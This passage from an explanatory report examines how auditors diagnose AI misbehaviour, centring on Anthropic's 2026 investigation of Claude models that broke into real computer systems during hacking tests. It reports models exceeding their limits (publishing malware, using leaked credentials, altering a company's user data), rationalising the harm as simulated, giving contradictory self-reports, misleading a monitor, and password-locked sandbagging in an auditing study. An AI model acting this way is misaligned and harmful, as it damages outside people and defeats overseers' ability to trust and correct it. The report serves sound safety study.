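The CHIVE researchers doubt that this happens often. They took four odd behaviours that a natural language autoencoder had helped to explain, including Claude answering English questions in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the right explanation was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor could get the same explanations by asking a language model, then test each with reruns.

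Four published cases are a small sample, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. A list of plausible causes is also useful only if the auditor can test them. The Russian replies, for example, probably came from faulty training examples, and an auditor could not have confirmed that by changing the prompt.

CHIVE's design also favours outside tests, because every behaviour it studies has a cause that an investigator found by editing prompts. The comparison probably leaves out causes that are too subtle for the investigator to find or that involve several parts of the prompt at once. For the causes it does include, the result is strong evidence against using these three tools to decide which explanation is right. The rules excluded activation patching, so the result doesn't apply to it.

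### Where outside tests fall short

Prompting can fail badly when someone has trained a model to deceive the people testing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team prepared five models. Two hid their abilities on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 hours of work on the models and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the deceptive models and judged all three harmless ones deceptive.

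The second team had relied mainly on prompts and transcripts. Linear probes gave better evidence and correctly signalled deception in one model, but the distracting habits also triggered them. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question was the most effective method, and it restored the full performance of both deceptive models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. This method requires permission to train the model, but it doesn't require interpreting the model's activations.

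Internal tools did better in a test of hidden motives. In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to find an objective it had trained into a model, and three succeeded. The teams had different access to both the model and its training data, so the result doesn't show how much reading activations contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a similar task to AI agents. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, which Anthropic says included putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Agents with a natural language autoencoder were better than baseline agents at finding the motive behind these habits, and could find it without the training data. The internal tool clearly succeeded here, but researchers had again trained the motive into the model.

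The three large studies also didn't test everything internal tools are for. They scored tools on naming a behaviour or predicting it, so a tool that correctly located the mechanism would have scored no higher unless this also helped with the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that black-box methods perform well but objects that they don't show why a safeguard failed, which components were responsible or how to repair it. A lender may need this information to fix its model.

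Other questions concern what a model represents internally that doesn't appear in its output. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model suspected that it was being tested. Researchers can make a test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but a change alone doesn't show that suspicion was the reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs of suspicion in the activations. These signs were more common in tests than in real conversations, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This pattern fits a tool that detects suspicion, but the tool might instead have detected features that make a text look like a test. The researchers had no independent record of what the model suspected, so they couldn't measure how often the tool was wrong.

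## What did each kind of evidence show in one real investigation?

In 2026 Anthropic investigated several Claude models that had broken into real computer systems, in some cases while describing the systems as a simulation. It used transcripts, the models' stated reasons, reruns and tools that read activations. Between July and September, it changed its mind about what had gone wrong.

The incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, not while customers were using them. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a machine at a fictional organisation and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside testing company had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and the effects were real:

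| Model | What it did outside the exercise |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database |
| An internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and altered its users' data |
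| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after its target had failed and it had been unable to end the task |

Anthropic was investigating its own models, so it had far more access than an outsider would, but it also had a stake in how serious the incidents looked.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model may take a harmful action for benign reasons, and calls finding out why it acted "model forensics". Mythos 5 might have mistaken the internet for part of the exercise, in which case the main remedy would be to configure tests properly. If it carried on despite good reason to think that the systems were real, something was also wrong with the model.

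### The transcripts

The transcripts recorded what the models did over sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Without them, the incidents might have stayed unknown. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Transcripts can reveal an incident only if someone reads them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth incident from January.

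Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. According to Anthropic's September assessment, this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the earlier search provided, though Claude would not have reviewed any case that the initial scan missed. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considers significantly less severe, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

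Anthropic corrected two basic facts in its September assessment a day after publishing it. It said that the malicious package had been available for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and that the research model had entered one neighbouring system rather than several. Part of the account also has support from outside the company, as Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* of a newsletter that someone outside Anthropic had correctly identified the package.

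### What the model said it believed

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates and took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that they were staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. When security companies' automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

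In July, Anthropic accepted the model's account. The company wrote that Claude "believed" the repository was part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described motivated reasoning and recklessness as alignment failures, but left open how much the models had known. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

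The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been more careful about a separate incident involving Mythos 5 in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers saying in August that they were not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

The stated reasons were still useful because they showed that the model had considered the danger and how it had dismissed it. In them, the model also remarked five times that the next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Anthropic suspects that the model was more broadly indifferent to whether the internet was real, but it made none of these remarks while considering a harmful action.

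The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. To work on both models, a monitor would need to judge the actions with and without the reasoning.

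### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. It later rose to about 40% after the software condensed the long transcript into a summary for the second time, so the answers depended on more than the evidence.

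The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk, such as a 10% chance, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

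Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief and made up an answer each time. Either way, an investigator who asked only once could have reached almost any conclusion.

### The same evidence out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that a system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79% of the results real. During the incident, the model had clearly called a result real only three times, about 1% of the results by Anthropic's count. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

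The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and nobody had asked it. The original had also read instructions saying it had no internet access. A good simulation contains many realistic details, so a model that has been told it is in one has some reason to discount them.

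The research model provides a fairer comparison because its run included a long stretch of reasoning about whether the internet was real. Copies of the model that saw the evidence from that stretch one piece at a time classified 66% of it as real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The gap is smaller but still large. When Anthropic accused this model of bias, its replies accepted at least part of the charge every time.

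### Rerunning the model with changes

The results so far concern what Mythos 5 said. To find out what affected its actions, Anthropic chose points in the transcript, changed the text before them, restarted the model from there, and let it continue for five turns. Another Claude model simulated the responses from the outside world, so nothing real was at risk.

One of these points was just before the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. The share of reruns in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that this looked like the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and that it was proceeding regardless.

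This is the strongest evidence of recklessness because it doesn't depend on what the model privately believed. A model that thinks it may be attacking real people should stop and check, even if it still thinks a simulation is more likely.

When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

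The timing of an instruction also affected whether the model stopped. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the message came last, but stopped in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

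With Opus 4.7, the reruns pointed to a different problem. That model openly said its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested both ideas by adding text to the transcript:

| Text added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice in the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
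| A message from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading data. More evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already accepted that. It had failed to check whether it had permission. A log would show a model attacking outsiders in both incidents, but a lender or developer trying to prevent a repeat would need to fix a different problem in each.

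Reruns also corrected an impression from a single transcript. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the research model, the most recent of the three it then knew about, had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. In the other reruns, the model might have stopped later or continued indefinitely.

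The changed transcripts still contained the model's earlier bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and the made-up responses may have been unrealistic. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulations of a similar exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. This time it was right, so these rates are hard to apply to the real internet.

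### Inside the model

Neither the transcripts nor the reruns could show whether Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic looked for them with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation.

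A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, 11.6% of positions had activations resembling those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps", versus 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

Both results are consistent with a model that privately doubted what it was writing, but they could have other explanations. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the 44 signals would be more informative if compared with the number it produces when a model really is in a simulation. An activation might also represent that a payment page looks genuine without the model having concluded that the page is genuine. Anthropic didn't change these activations to see whether the model would act differently, so the signals don't show that any doubt affected its behaviour.

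The autoencoder's output also suggested that the model was rationalising. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions may just summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that it was in a simulation and would probably have continued.

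Anthropic also compared two kinds of answer from the research model. It found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said that it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with its task. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, so the tool doesn't report rationalisation everywhere. The innocent reading is still possible, because the answers in which the model stopped contain no argument for continuing that the tool could summarise.

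### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. The model was right that these tasks were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. However, the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't steadily rewarding it.

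In an experiment that went beyond the records, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the finished model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. The experiment shows that the exercises can reduce the bias, but Anthropic still doesn't know of a single root cause.

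### Which methods Anthropic trusted

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about reruns and internal tools, which are sensitive to details of the setup and leave more room for interpretation.

This order is surprising, given that the July error came from relying on the chain of thought. Experience helps investigators recognise a method's usual faults, but both of the trusted methods, unlike reruns, depend on the model knowing its reasons and reporting them honestly, which was in doubt. Anthropic also says that, among results that AI graders had scored, it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the reruns. A grader who is too strict or too lenient will distort both sides of a comparison in much the same way.

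The case that Mythos 5 was reckless rests mainly on the transcript and the reruns, and would be about as strong if the internal tools had found nothing. Those tools matter more for judging whether the model was sincere. Anthropic calls their results inconclusive on their own, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Checks from outside

The best outside support comes from AISI's investigation of its own incident. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project.

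In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) condensed that transcript into a summary and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every simulated rerun. When the summary also told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 reruns. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

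In Anthropic's reruns, by contrast, one clear statement had been enough to end the original plan. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference, though the incidents also differed in other ways. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result, while AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work.

AISI is not the developer, and its findings support the diagnosis of motivated reasoning. However, AISI had run the test that went wrong, and AISI and the developer shared their findings as they worked.

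METR is supposed to provide a more independent view. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the model and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents and gives it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. METR did not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

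Two other METR reports about Anthropic show how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but let METR share its main conclusions about risk.

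Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of the model's actions and stated reasons, but they can't check the reruns or the work on activations from the transcript.
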